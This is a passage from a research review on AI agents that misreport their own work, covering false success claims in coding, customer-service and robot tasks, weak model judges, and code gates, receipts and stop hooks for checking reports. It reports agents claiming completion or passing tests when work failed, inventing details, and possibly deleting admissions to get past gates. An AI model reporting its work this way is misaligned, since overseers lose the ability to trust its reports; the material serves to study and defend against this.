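To find out what agents get wrong, Yang and colleagues separately collected cases in which a user challenged an agent's claim and the agent then conceded. They sorted 339 such claims into four categories with eleven subtypes, and a claim could belong to more than one category.

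| Category | Share | Subtypes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | Incomplete work; conditions not handled; an intermediate step taken as proof that the whole works | An agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes to the wrong repository and reported "Done" |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | Wrong quantities; wrong account of actions; wrong check results | An agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were 10 |
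| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | Unsupported causes; incorrect rules about how a tool behaves | An agent blamed one audio component for silent playback without isolating it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | Wrong source; wrong object; wrong version | An agent placed a fix in a pull request that had merged an hour before the fix existed |

Most of these claims came with real edits, tests and pushes. The 225 tests in the first example did pass, so a gate that only ran the tests would have accepted the work. The shares may not hold for misreports in general, because the collection contains only problems that a user noticed and the agent admitted.

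Sorting out such a problem took a mean of 4.3 further messages from the user (median 3) and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time (median 5.6). Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.3% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 17.9% in other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction was probably with the software, which often still didn't work, rather than with the false report.

Yang and colleagues drew their cases from an earlier, larger study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 sessions for moments when a developer corrected or objected to an agent. Of the 16,118 problems found, 22.58% involved an agent misstating the status of its own work. Between February 2025 and April 2026, problems became less frequent overall, but a growing share of them involved misreporting. Tang and colleagues suggest, though they didn't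 test this, that training may reward working code more than accurate reports because tests can measure only whether the code works.

### False success in customer service

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often agents falsely claimed success in 9,876 runs of τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark with the airline tasks. The runs came from eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In the airline and retail domains, 45 to 48% of failed runs ended with a claim of success. Across all three domains, the share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

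A run labelled a "false success" may not contain a false claim. Advani applied the label to a failed run if its closing message contained a phrase such as "has been processed" and no phrase such as "I'm unable". A person who read 200 of the transcripts agreed with 91.5% of the labels. But the phrases don't show whether the claimed action took place. An agent that cancels a ticket against the airline's policy and accurately reports the cancellation would meet the definition, so the count probably includes some silent policy violations.

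Advani found a higher rate, 75.8%, on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in apps for payments, music and email. Those agents wrote "success" or "fail" to a database, so the rate doesn't depend on interpreting their wording. However, the models were older, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and the figure leaves out runs that ended without a status.

In τ²-bench's telecom domain, only 3% of failures ended in false success. The simulated customer there can check the state independently of the agent. If the agent says the connection works when it doesn't, the customer can object, and the agent must then keep working or admit that it failed. The low rate is consistent with outside checking suppressing false success.

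Telecom is only one domain, with 15 cases, and it differs from the other two in more than the customer's ability to check the agent's claims. Its tasks involve troubleshooting, where handing a difficult problem to a human may be more natural than in a refund request. The phrase list may also suit refunds and bookings better than repairs. Because Advani classified only closing messages, the figure doesn't show whether agents made fewer false claims or made them earlier and then withdrew them. A fair test would keep the tasks the same and vary only whether the customer can check.

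τ²-bench has a mode that comes close to this, in which the agent works without a customer and declares the task finished itself. According to Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, one model ended 63 of the 114 telecom tasks in this mode with the goal unmet. In one run, an agent declared itself done with a measured connection speed of 27.5 Mbps when the task required at least 200. That fits the idea that the customer's checks matter, but removing the customer changes the task in other ways too.

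### Why the rates differ

The rates in these studies range from 3% to 80%, largely because they answer different questions.

| Study | Misreports counted | Out of | Rate | On a different base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | False claims of a full review, and silence about a gap | Incomplete reviews | 80.4% | 55% of all reviews |
| Advani, airline and retail | Claims of success | Failed runs | 45–48% | About 10% of all runs |
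| Yang and colleagues | Reports with at least one unfaithful claim | Sampled work reports | 37.2% | About 20% of individual claims |
| Tang and colleagues | Misstatements about the agent's own work | Problems that developers raised | 22.6% | About 18 per 100 sessions |

The last column is calculated from the published counts, except for the figure for individual claims, which is estimated from the accuracy of Yang and colleagues' detector.

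OverclaimBench and Advani's study both start from runs in which something had gone wrong, so their rates measure how agents report bad outcomes, not how often reports are false overall. Yang and colleagues count whole reports, and longer reports have more chances to include an unsupported claim. Tang and colleagues can count only what a developer noticed and complained about, so their figure is probably too low.

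Someone who receives a report also needs to know how likely apparently complete work is to be complete. In OverclaimBench, at least 63% of the reports that mentioned no gaps were about incomplete reviews. The figure is probably much lower for routine work, but none of these studies measured it.

### Reports made during a task

Some harnesses ask the model for its status while it works and use the answer to decide whether to continue. In September, Wang and colleagues tested how accurate these reports are. They required agents on τ²-bench to end every message to the customer with one of four tags: still gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or completed. A program replayed the conversation in a fresh copy of the environment to work out the right tag. It accepted either of the first two tags before the agent had acted, because the database is the same in both cases.

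Of eleven models that ran all the telecom tasks, four usually left the tag out. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 included it, and their tags were right in over 90% of messages before they acted and 87 to 89% after the task was complete, but in only 6 to 12% of messages in between. Among the five models that did worst mid-task, 82 to 90% of the wrong tags understated progress by naming a stage the agent had already passed, and 10 to 18% marked the task complete too early.

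Newer models had the opposite weakness of reporting finished work as unfinished. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra were right in 74 to 100% of mid-task messages but in only 48 to 64% of messages after completion. This caution may be reasonable, because the benchmark treats some tasks as complete once the agent has transferred the customer to a human, even though the customer's problem remains. Agents also tended to wait for the customer to confirm the fix before reporting the task complete. Astra's result also depends on the parser, because Astra wrapped its tags in extra formatting and a strict parser scored every one of them as wrong.

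Wang and colleagues also scripted conversations that varied the agent's circumstances but kept its progress on the task the same. When they took away a tool the agent needed and assigned the remaining step to another system, false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. The agent had nothing left to do, although the task was unfinished, so the models may have been reporting on their own part of the work.

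Relying on agents to report when they are done can reduce the number of tasks they complete. In a further test with eight models, the completion rate was 13 percentage points lower when the harness waited for a completion tag than when it stopped once the model made no more tool calls. Of the runs that required a tag, 22.7% ended because the tag was missing and 1.6% ended because the model falsely reported completion. The tag instructions also changed the prompt, so the stopping rule may not account for the whole difference.

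### Do model judges notice?

Many teams have a second model read an agent's transcript and decide whether the task succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on τ²-bench: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. He measured each judge's *AUROC*, the chance that the judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. No judge scored above 0.65 with any of five prompts, or with a sixth version that included the benchmark's list of expected actions.

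Advani attributes this to confident closing language. Three of the judges rated transcripts with wording such as "successfully" as more complete than transcripts that admitted failure, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever the true outcome. Confident language can't be the only cause, because deleting the closing message raised Sonnet's score only from 0.576 to 0.640. When Advani deleted everything the agent had written and left only the customer's requests and the tool records, no judge scored above 0.605. The judges evidently also had trouble working out whether a series of tool calls had produced the right result.

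Much simpler classifiers, which only count words and pairs of words, did better. Advani trained them on transcripts with known outcomes, and they scored about 0.83 on tasks outside the training data. They depend on the vocabulary of the domain, so a classifier trained on airline transcripts and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, scored 0.70 at best. Some of the advantage could come from the labels, because Advani used phrases in the closing messages to define false success. But removing those messages from the training text barely changed the score, so this probably isn't the main reason.

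Advani reports that if a reviewer checks the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier finds 72% of false successes and the best judge finds 13%. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of runs in the classifier's test and nearly half in the judge's. Even a perfect judge that flagged a tenth of the runs in its test could have found only about a fifth of the false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of false successes, so the classifier's 0.83 against the judge's 0.64 is the fairer comparison.

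The other is the AppWorld result, where the best judge scored 0.54 and a classifier 0.95. That test compares false successes with failures that the agent admitted. Both are failures, so a judge that correctly marked every run as incomplete, with equal confidence, would score 0.5. Separating the two groups also has little practical use, because the status the agent wrote already separates them.

Judges may also lack the evidence they need. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that a judge that only reads text can't see files, database records or the results of running code unless someone includes them. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) measured the effect of missing evidence in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, though on written answers rather than agents' work. They tested three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more. When the judges saw only the output, they could barely tell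 sound claims from faulty ones, with balanced accuracies of 0.57 to 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. Showing them the source text raised the accuracies to 0.78 to 0.80, a far larger difference than that between the judges.

Kumar and colleagues then had a model revise its answers using the judge's complaints. On a test of instruction following, the share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70% when the judge didn't have the instructions. Telling the model to revise without giving it any complaints raised the share to 87%. Reflection can therefore work worse with a judge that lacks the right evidence than with no judge.

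A recent model with access to the agent's records does much better. Yang and colleagues' *FaithDetector* uses GPT-6 Astra to split a report into claims, compare each with the log of what the agent did before writing the report, and return a verdict with the evidence. Its prompts draw on the four categories of misreport. The detector caught 87.0% of the unfaithful claims (its recall), and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful (its precision). The F1 score combines these two measures, and the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims, called macro-F1, was 93.06%.

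Given the same records and asked only "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?", the same model reached a macro-F1 of 80.42% and caught 59.7% of the unfaithful claims. Some of that gap may come from the open-ended question, which didn't require a verdict on every claim. Still, even this simple version did well enough to suggest that Advani's results don't apply to every judge. GPT-6 Astra is newer than any of Advani's judges, and it had an easier question. The log is usually enough to show whether a particular sentence is supported, but judging whether a customer's problem was handled correctly also requires knowing the policy and what the customer wanted.

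FaithDetector is still a model judge, and its score leaves out claims that the annotators couldn't settle. In one case it detected that a promised "infinite scroll" was really a "Load more" button, a discrepancy the simpler version missed. In another it flagged a correct claim that an installation had created a file, because the agent had never checked that the file existed.

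## Can checks in code make agents' reports more truthful?

FaithDetector uses a model to judge whether a report matches the log of what the agent did. In a report gate, a program makes the comparison instead, and the harness holds back any report that fails. This works only for claims that a program can look up, and few experiments have measured how much it helps.

### How a report gate works

1. The agent states its claims in fixed fields, such as the number of files it reviewed or the command that ran the tests.
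2. For each field, a program retrieves the matching record, such as a list of file reads, an exit code or a row in a database.
3. If every claim matches its record, the harness releases the report.
4. If a claim has no support, the harness returns the report with the mismatch, and the agent revises it. The number of returns is limited, as in any gated loop.

Suppose a user asks for a review of 40 source files, and the agent submits a report with `files_reviewed: 40`. The gate searches the tool results for text from each file and finds 31. It returns the report with a message that the log shows 31 files and a list of the other nine. The agent can pass the gate by changing the number to 31 and listing the nine as unread, or by reading the nine and keeping the 40.

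The first fix makes the report accurate but leaves the review incomplete. A *completion gate* is stricter because it accepts the agent's claim to be finished only when the work meets a set condition, in this case that the agent has read all 40 files.

The right record depends on the claim, and each record leaves something open:

| Claim | Record to check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| "I reviewed 31 files" | Tool results that contain the files' text | Whether the agent examined them properly |
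| "All tests pass" | Exit code of a test run made after the last edit | Whether the tests cover the task |
| "I refunded the order" | The order's row in the database | Whether the customer was entitled to a refund |
| "I didn't change the settings" | Every tool call in the session | Changes made by a route that isn't logged |

The last claim takes more work to check than the others. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), the verifier confirms that something happened from the events cited for the claim, but to confirm that something did not happen, it has to search all the recorded tool calls.

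In OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues wrote a program that computed which files had reached each agent. That is most of what a report gate needs, but they used it to score finished reports, not to send them back for revision.

Even when every field is correct, the agent may write something different in its message to the user. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) describes a planning system that accepts an operation as complete only if the verifier cites records that exist and all the deterministic checks pass. A model then writes the reply from the accepted records. The paper acknowledges that the reply may still be unfaithful to them, because the final check covers only its format. If the reply is malformed, code writes a summary of the records instead. If code always wrote the factual part, that part would match the records, but the prose would be stiffer.

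### Records the agent can't change

A report gate can be no more reliable than the records it checks. In *Bounded Loops*, the harness keeps its ledger outside the agent's workspace, so the agent can't edit it. The ledger also stores the agent's claims to be finished, but no rule uses them. The paper proposes testing this with an agent that always claims completion and a gate that always refuses. To pass, the run must stop without ever counting as done.

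Signed receipts offer further protection. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the software that runs each tool call also writes a receipt containing the tool's name, fingerprints of the input and output, the number of results, and facts such as the senders of emails. The software signs the receipt with a key that the model never sees. If the agent reports five emails and the receipt records three, the program flags the claim.

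Basu tested this on 1,800 scripted scenarios, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. The system caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened, 87.6% of wrong counts and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing. A program can easily compare two numbers, so many of the misses probably occur because the system fails to link a sentence to the right receipt. Linking relies partly on the model tagging its own claims, and models followed the tagging instructions in only about 85 to 92% of replies. These results measure how well the system detects errors, but not whether agents write better reports after it flags one.

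Records can also go out of date. A test run from before the last edit doesn't show that the current code passes. *Assay* (2026), a system that keeps a signed ledger of claims about a codebase, tracks which claims have gone stale. Its gate fails a change that lacks fresh, reviewed evidence.

A gate that trusts exit codes can approve a false report, because the exit code itself can be wrong. By convention, a command returns exit code 0 when it succeeds. But many commands prompt for input before they act, and if the harness has closed the command's input, nobody can respond. In *RECEIPT*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 156 such commands with closed input. Eighteen of them (11.5%) returned 0 without doing their task. For example, `docker system prune`, which should delete unused data, deleted nothing. The rate among all commands is surely much lower, because the sample contained only commands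 that prompt for input. Still, seven of the eight harnesses in the study close the input when no terminal is attached.

Yang and colleagues built a tool that keeps the input open, finds out from the operating system what a stalled command is waiting for, and passes this to the agent. They tested it with five older open models (four from the Qwen2.5 family and Llama-3.1-70B) on 15 tasks in which a question blocked the required action. They ran each version 225 times.

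| What happens when a command asks a question | Tasks completed | False successes |
|---|---|---|
| Input is closed | 153 | 34 |
| Input stays open and the command waits | 158 | 28 |
| The tool interrupts the command and gives a one-line notice | 162 | 20 |
| The tool interrupts the command and explains what it was waiting for | 176 | 9 |

False successes fell partly because fewer runs failed, but the share of failed runs that ended in a false success also fell, from 47% to 18%. The tool never blocked a report, so in these tasks accurate information was enough to prevent most of the false claims. But the tasks were built around this one kind of misleading record, and the tool can't help with false claims that have other causes.

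### Finding claims in ordinary prose

Most agents report in free text, so a gate first has to find the claims. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) uses a small neural network to pick out sentences in which the agent claims to have changed something. Code then looks for a signed receipt of a successful call that matches the action and any file, address or identifier in the sentence. If it finds none, it produces a request for the agent to correct the reply.

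In a test on 60 replies from two open models, many written after a deliberately caused fault, the system caught 25 of 26 unsupported replies. A version that looked for claims with fixed text patterns instead of a neural network caught none of them. But the full system also flagged 13 of the 34 sound replies. In six of these, the matching rules didn't recognise a tool's name, such as `git_commit`. In the other seven, the agent had honestly reported trying something and failing.

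Those seven errors are the more worrying ones, because an agent whose report is repeatedly rejected over an admission may delete the admission to get the report through. Maxwell considers a false alarm a minor problem because it causes one retry, but the test measured only detection, not what agents wrote on the retry. If reports have fixed fields, the program doesn't have to find claims in prose, though the agent can still leave a claim out of the form.

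Some claims can't be matched by lookup. For example, the claim "The regression was caused by the new cache" may rest on several files, a plot and a failed test. *Claim-to-evidence ledgers* record which evidence supports each conclusion of this kind. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) builds one from the log of a coding agent's session. Code extracts the messages, tool calls and results. A model then groups them into steps and draws links, such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports", between actions, files, tests and claims. A reviewer can start from a conclusion and follow the links back to the original output.

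The extracted records are deterministic, but the links are a model's interpretation, so Kim and colleagues recommend trusting the links less. The system helps a human reviewer and doesn't block anything. They demonstrate it on two GPT-5.5 sessions, one in data analysis and one in coding, but don't compare reviewers with and without the ledger.

In *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability*, Chen, Yu and Wang (2026) measured how well a model judges such links, using 2,335 claims from fact-checking datasets. The model sent back 1,270 of the 1,435 claims with missing, mixed or contrary evidence, but also 295 of the 900 supported ones. It wrongly rejected about a third of the supported claims, close to the rate in Maxwell's test, which would make a strict gate tiresome to work with.

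Numbers are easier to check in code. *ScientistOne* (2026), a system for automated research, measures the share of a paper's numerical claims that match an entry in the experiment log. It also reruns the submitted code to see whether the reported score can be reproduced. The log check excludes invented results, but a number that matches its log entry can still come from a badly designed experiment.

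### Stop hooks in coding agents

Users of coding agents can already build a gate of this kind with a *stop hook*, a script that the harness runs whenever the agent tries to end its turn. OpenAI's *Hooks*, the documentation for this feature in the coding agent Codex, sets out the sequence:

1. Codex passes the script the agent's last message and, if one exists, the location of the session transcript.
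2. The script runs whatever checks its author chose, such as the test suite.
3. To keep the agent working, the script returns the decision "block" with a reason, for example that two tests failed.
4. Codex turns the reason into a new prompt, and the agent continues.

The script therefore receives both the claim and the record that a report gate needs to compare. OpenAI warns that the transcript's format may change, so a script that depends on it can break after an update. A log written by the user's own tool-call hooks would be more stable, but those hooks don't yet intercept every kind of call.

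Claude Code has a similar hook. Anthropic documents a field that shows whether a stop hook has already made the agent continue, and advises checking it so that the agent doesn't run forever. The simplest way to use the field is to let the agent stop whenever the field is set, but then the agent gets only one forced retry and can stop even if the check fails again.

A run can therefore look successful when it isn't. Sarajčić (2026), in *The agent said it ran the checks*, found that Codex can report a completed turn and return exit code 0 after the hook has used up its permitted attempts. Software that starts Codex automatically should read the hook's recorded result instead.

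A hook that runs tests checks an agent's work but doesn't check its report. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) gives an example. In 11 of 36 steps, Codex running gpt-6.1-sol reported the task complete with all tests passing, although its code passed fewer than half of Dhuri's hidden tests. It had followed a general rules file and added a requirement that the tasks didn't contain. The agent's own tests did pass, so a stop hook that ran them would have let it finish, and a report gate would have confirmed its statement about the tests. The 11 steps come from only four small projects, where later steps inherited the first mistake, so they don't show how common this problem is.

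### What the model claims and what the harness accepts

There are few controlled comparisons of report gates. The closest is in *TraceGrant* (2026), a security system for agents that use tools. Before the agent starts, a model turns the user's request into a list of obligations, such as sending a particular payment. After each action, code compares the actual arguments and result with the obligation. A final-answer gate accepts a claim that the task is complete only when the agent has met every required obligation.

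The researchers built 126 test cases from 21 office, banking and travel tasks, and planted faults in most of them, such as a failed action or a premature claim of success. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent, the full system accepted none of the false completion claims. Without the checks on individual actions it accepted 58.2%, and without the final-answer gate it accepted 100%. The design almost guarantees the 100% figure, because only the gate can refuse a final claim.

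A separate experiment on the benchmark's ordinary tasks is more informative because it counted the false claims the model wrote, whether or not the system accepted them.

| Version | Tasks completed | False completion claims by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 80.7% | 9.8% |
| No check of results after each action | 68.4% | 16.3% |
| No list of obligations | 78.9% | 42.7% |
| Plan in the prompt, nothing enforced | 84.0% | 31.7% |

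The model made fewer false claims when code tracked which obligations were still open, so a harness can improve reports as well as filter them. Even in the full system, the model declared success too early in 9.8% of cases. The gate kept those claims from counting as completion, but a user reading the agent's messages as they appear could still see them, so the harness also has to hold back the text until it passes the gate.

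### Asking for evidence without checking it

Making the agent fill in fields may help even if no program reads them. In *Failure-Transparent Agents* (September 2026), Zhu, Xie and colleagues tested how models report a tool failure that they can plainly see. They wrote 100 tasks in which a required tool had already failed, for example because an attachment was missing or a test runner had crashed. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, answered each task twice under each of three sets of instructions, and people labelled all 3,600 responses.

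| Outcome | Ordinary prompt | Instruction to be transparent | Four required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| False success | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| Invented detail | 28.3% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Useful response | 74.9% | 89.2% | 98.8% |

The four fields were status, evidence, limitation and next action. With them, every model's false success rate was between 0% and 2%. The general instruction was less reliable, cutting Sonnet 5's rate from 34.0% to 3.0% but Nemotron Super 3's only from 26.5% to 20.5%.

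No program checked the fields, so a model could have written anything under "evidence". This is therefore evidence about prompting rather than gates. The prompt with the fields also differed from the others in its wording and rules, so Zhu and colleagues can't tell which part made the difference.

The errors also clustered in prompts that pressed for an answer. A fifth of the tasks demanded a choice between options, and on these the first three models falsely claimed success in 85.0% of responses to the ordinary prompt. Another fifth asked the model to hide the failure. The rate there must have been roughly 55% to account for the overall average, because false success was near zero on the remaining tasks, including those that stressed urgency. The fields may have worked largely by giving the model an acceptable way not to answer, and they would improve little on tasks without such pressure.

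Every task involved a failed tool, so the study can't show whether the fields make models too cautious when a tool has worked. A model that always reported failure would have had a perfect false-success score. The annotators could often tell from the format which reports came from the version with fields. The study also doesn't report whether a second annotator would have agreed with the labels.

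Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, studied a related problem in coding agents that face an obstacle they can't remove, such as a read-only source folder. Agents could already submit their work marked as unverified, and adding a tool for asking a human for help cut the share of runs that used up their whole budget from 34.0% to 6.7%. A gate that rejects claims of completion needs a similar option, because otherwise the agent has no honest way to finish.

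The tool also required a structured ticket. A model judge found that the tickets almost always named the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7% only partly described the agent's progress and testing. The tool's description lists the obstacle, the evidence, the attempted fixes and the help needed, but apparently not progress or test results. Agents seem to have reported what they were asked for. This matches the result for the four fields and suggests that the choice of fields matters a great deal.

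### Why checking each step doesn't check the task

Robot tasks test how far accurate feedback on single actions can go. In *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, November 2026), coding agents controlled robot arms in 30 simulated tasks, such as building a house from a picture. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 still declared success 82.1% of the time when it failed a task, and Codex with GPT-6 Astra did so 70.9% of the time.

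Bai and colleagues then added code that used the robot's sensors to check whether each grasp and placement had worked. One version reported failed actions to the agent, and another also retried them.

| Version (60 runs each) | Success | Failed runs that ended in a claim of completion |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 73.3% | 87.5% |
| Agent told which actions failed | 73.3% | 81.2% |
| Failed actions also retried | 66.7% | 75.0% |

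The drop from 87.5% to 81.2% is a difference of one run, with 13 false claims instead of 14 among the 16 failed runs in each of the first two versions. With retries, there were 15 false claims among 20 failures. The checks agreed with human labels on 97.3% of grasps but only 80.0% of placements, and they only informed the agent. A gate that blocked the final claim might have had a larger effect, but it would have needed a way to check whether the whole task had succeeded.

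Checks on individual actions can't supply that, because every step can pass its own check while the task fails, as with VReAct's chain of subtasks. The plan may be wrong, a step may be missing, or a later step may undo an earlier one. Claude Code, controlling a real robot, placed three dominoes without checking their spacing and wrongly declared the task complete. Each domino can stand where the agent meant to put it and still be too far from the next one to knock it over.

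The same applies to software. In TraceGrant's test without the final-answer gate, the checks on individual actions still caught every planted execution fault, but the system accepted every false claim that the whole task was done.

For the robots, evidence about the whole task was often available. A fresh model, shown only the final camera images the agent had already received, recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's as failures. The agents made most of these claims without looking at the scene again. A harness could at least require a new image before accepting a claim of completion, although a model would still have to judge what the image shows.

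## What does a gate miss, and how does it fail?

The robot tasks had no program that could check the finished work. Where such a program exists, it can still pass incorrect work, reject correct work, or stop distinguishing between them without anyone noticing. Some agents also pass the check without doing the task.

### Checks that cover too little

A gate enforces only the requirements that someone has turned into code. For example, one of the 15 HumanEval answers that passed Ray and Goyal's visible test was wrong.

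To find out how much a check misses, a developer needs to compare it with a better one. Wang and Qi (2026) did this in October in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, using 80 runs of τ²-bench's airline tasks. Their reference check compared the final database with the correct one and, in the few runs where it mattered, also checked what the agent had told the customer. By that standard, 38 runs were right and 42 were wrong.

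| Check | Wrong runs passed | Right runs rejected | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that compares the agent's actions with a reference list (72 runs) | 21% | 12% | 0.67 |
| Model judge with written criteria | 10% | 21% | 0.70 |
| Accept everything | 100% | 0% | 0 |

*Verifier strength* is the correlation between a check's verdicts and those of the reference, on a scale from −1 to 1. The judge passed 30 right runs and 4 wrong ones, and rejected 38 wrong runs and 8 right ones. Its strength is therefore

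(30 × 38 − 4 × 8) / √(34 × 46 × 38 × 42) = 0.70

where the numbers under the root are the totals of passes, rejections, right runs and wrong runs. A check that always gives the same verdict scores 0, although its accuracy could look respectable if most runs happened to be right.

In this comparison, the code check was no stronger than the judge. An agent can take every listed action and then spoil the result with an extra one, which may explain some of the code check's false acceptances.

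Wang and Qi count tasks instead of runs because all four wrong runs that the judge passed were attempts at the same task. The smaller sample raises the upper limit on the judge's false-acceptance rate from about 20% to about 37%. A gate must be tested on many different failures to show that it rarely passes wrong work. A gate that passes 5% of wrong work has a 0.95^*n* chance of rejecting all of *n* independent failures, and this drops below 5% only when *n* reaches 59. Any failure that the gate lets through can become a new test.

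### Tests written by a model

Writing good tests takes time, so developers often have the model write them. These tests can pass wrong code. In the Reflexion experiments, about 1% of the accepted HumanEval solutions and 16% of the accepted MBPP solutions were wrong.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (August 2026) found in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* that model-written tests also make the opposite error, rejecting correct solutions, and do so much more often. They had models write a test suite for each of 164 HumanEval problems from its description. They ran the suites on 1,560 right and 904 wrong solutions, which they had labelled with a stricter set of existing tests. The suites rejected at least 94% of the wrong solutions, but they also rejected 58 to 92% of the right ones, depending on which model wrote the tests, and slightly more with Mistral-7B.

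The usual cause was a wrong expected result. Of the 164 suites that Qwen2.5-14B wrote in a separate audit, 115 ran but rejected the benchmark's own reference solution because its output didn't match, and only 15 crashed. Even one mistake, such as expecting the median of `[1, 3, 5, 7]` to be 5, makes a suite reject every correct program. If each of a suite's ten expected results has a 90% chance of being right, the suite has only a 35% chance of containing no mistakes. This may partly explain why the same models were much better at judging single solutions than at writing tests.

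Solutions that passed were usually correct. For the Qwen models, 90 to 96% of them were, compared with 63% of the whole collection. Reflexion's result on MBPP was worse, perhaps because the same model wrote both the code and the tests. If it misread the task, both could contain the same mistake.

Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the false rejections by running each suite on a solution known to be correct and discarding any suite that rejected it.

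| Model that wrote the tests | Right solutions rejected, all suites | Right solutions rejected, kept suites | Wrong solutions rejected, kept suites | Suites kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 57.8% | 1.4% | 91.9% | 39.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.1% | 2.5% | 91.9% | 26.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.9% | 0% | 85.7% | 13.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.6% | 0% | 54.2% | 4.9% |

This reduced false rejections to about 5% or less for every model, but it also eliminated most of the suites. Only eight of Mistral-7B's suites remained, and two of those accepted every solution, right or wrong.

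Many of the discarded suites were repairable. Chen and colleagues kept the inputs the model had chosen, ran the known-correct solution on them, and replaced each wrong expected result with that solution's output. In a second set of suites by Qwen2.5-14B, this raised the usable share from 20.7% to 69.0%. The repaired suites rejected 94.6% of wrong solutions and 3.6% of right ones. So the model had chosen useful inputs but often got the expected results wrong. The suites that still failed contained requirements the model had invented, such as an error message for an input that the task never mentioned.

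These error rates are somewhat too low, because Qwen models had also written the solutions used in the test. The repaired suites from three of the models rejected between 7.5% and 16.1% of correct solutions from other model families. Both remedies also need a known-correct solution, and producing one is often the agent's whole task. They suit jobs such as translating or restructuring an existing program, where the old version can supply the expected results.

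Newer models also write tests that reject correct solutions. With reasoning off, test suites by GPT-5.1 accepted 36% of correct solutions and those by Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 44%. On a subset of 80 problems, turning reasoning on raised Opus's share from 49% to 79%. GPT-5.1's share fell from 39% to 32%, but that change could be due to chance. All of these models wrote their tests in one attempt. An agent that runs its tests and investigates each failure may do better, if it considers that the test could be wrong.

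### Gates that stop working without notice

A gate can also lose its effect when someone changes a model, a setting or a file format. Wang and Qi, of the software company Uniphore, found a case in their own platform, which revises customer-service agents automatically. Before the platform fine-tunes a model, a model judge (Claude Haiku 4.5) acts as a gate and scores the variety of the training examples from 0 to 1. It is instructed to reward examples drawn from many starting tasks and to penalise sets in which one task dominates.

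The gate had always returned a score, so the team had assumed that it worked. To test it, they varied how many of the examples came from the most common task:

| Training set and instructions | Lowest possible share | 50% | 67% | About 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six starting tasks, original instructions | 0.938 | 0.506 | 0.445 | 0.371 |
| Three starting tasks, original instructions | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
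| Three starting tasks, numerical limit added | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.090 |

With six starting tasks, the gate penalised imbalance as intended, but with three it returned exactly 0.250 in all 40 runs. Wang and Qi call this *silent gate collapse*. The gate produced no error, and its score looked like a confident answer. Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 responded to imbalance when given the same three-task sets. Using more tasks did not always prevent collapse. For another agent, the Haiku gate worked with three starting tasks but collapsed with four, five and eight.

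Wang and Qi recommend a test called "delete the signal". The developer removes every trace of the property the gate is supposed to measure and checks whether the score changes. In the three-task case the score stayed at 0.250, so the gate had not been measuring imbalance. The test took 40 model calls. The developer needs to repeat it after every change to the model, the prompt or the request format, because a strength measured in one configuration may not hold in another.

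They also advise checking that the settings a gate relies on take effect. Their company's gateway had been dropping the required output format from requests without reporting an error.

The gate started working when its instructions capped the score at 0.10 if one task supplied more than half of the examples. But the input already included that share as a number, so one line of code could have enforced the cap without a model.

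A code gate can stop catching faults without raising an error. Some test runners report success when they find no tests, so renaming a folder can make a gate pass everything. A gate that searches a log for error messages stops finding them if their wording changes. Submitting work with a known fault from time to time would reveal these failures, and submitting known-good work would catch a gate that has started to reject everything.

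Since a gate may fail unnoticed, Wang and Qi also measure how well the platform can undo a bad change. Under their rule, a change may go live without human approval only if the platform has kept the old version and the gate's measured strength is above a set minimum. In their airline tests, restoring a saved prompt returned the agent to its original behaviour, within the normal variation between runs. When a model had to write the reversal without seeing the old prompt, the share of tasks that returned to their original outcome was 16 percentage points lower than that variation would explain.

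Even a perfect restoration can't undo what happened while the change was live. Three changes that the gate had approved altered the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation. About as many tasks improved as got worse, so most of the effect didn't show in the average success rate. The experiments don't show how strong a gate needs to be. A gate with zero strength picked changes that scored 6.7 points lower than a perfect gate's, but with only 20 test tasks the difference could be due to chance.

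### Passing the check without doing the task

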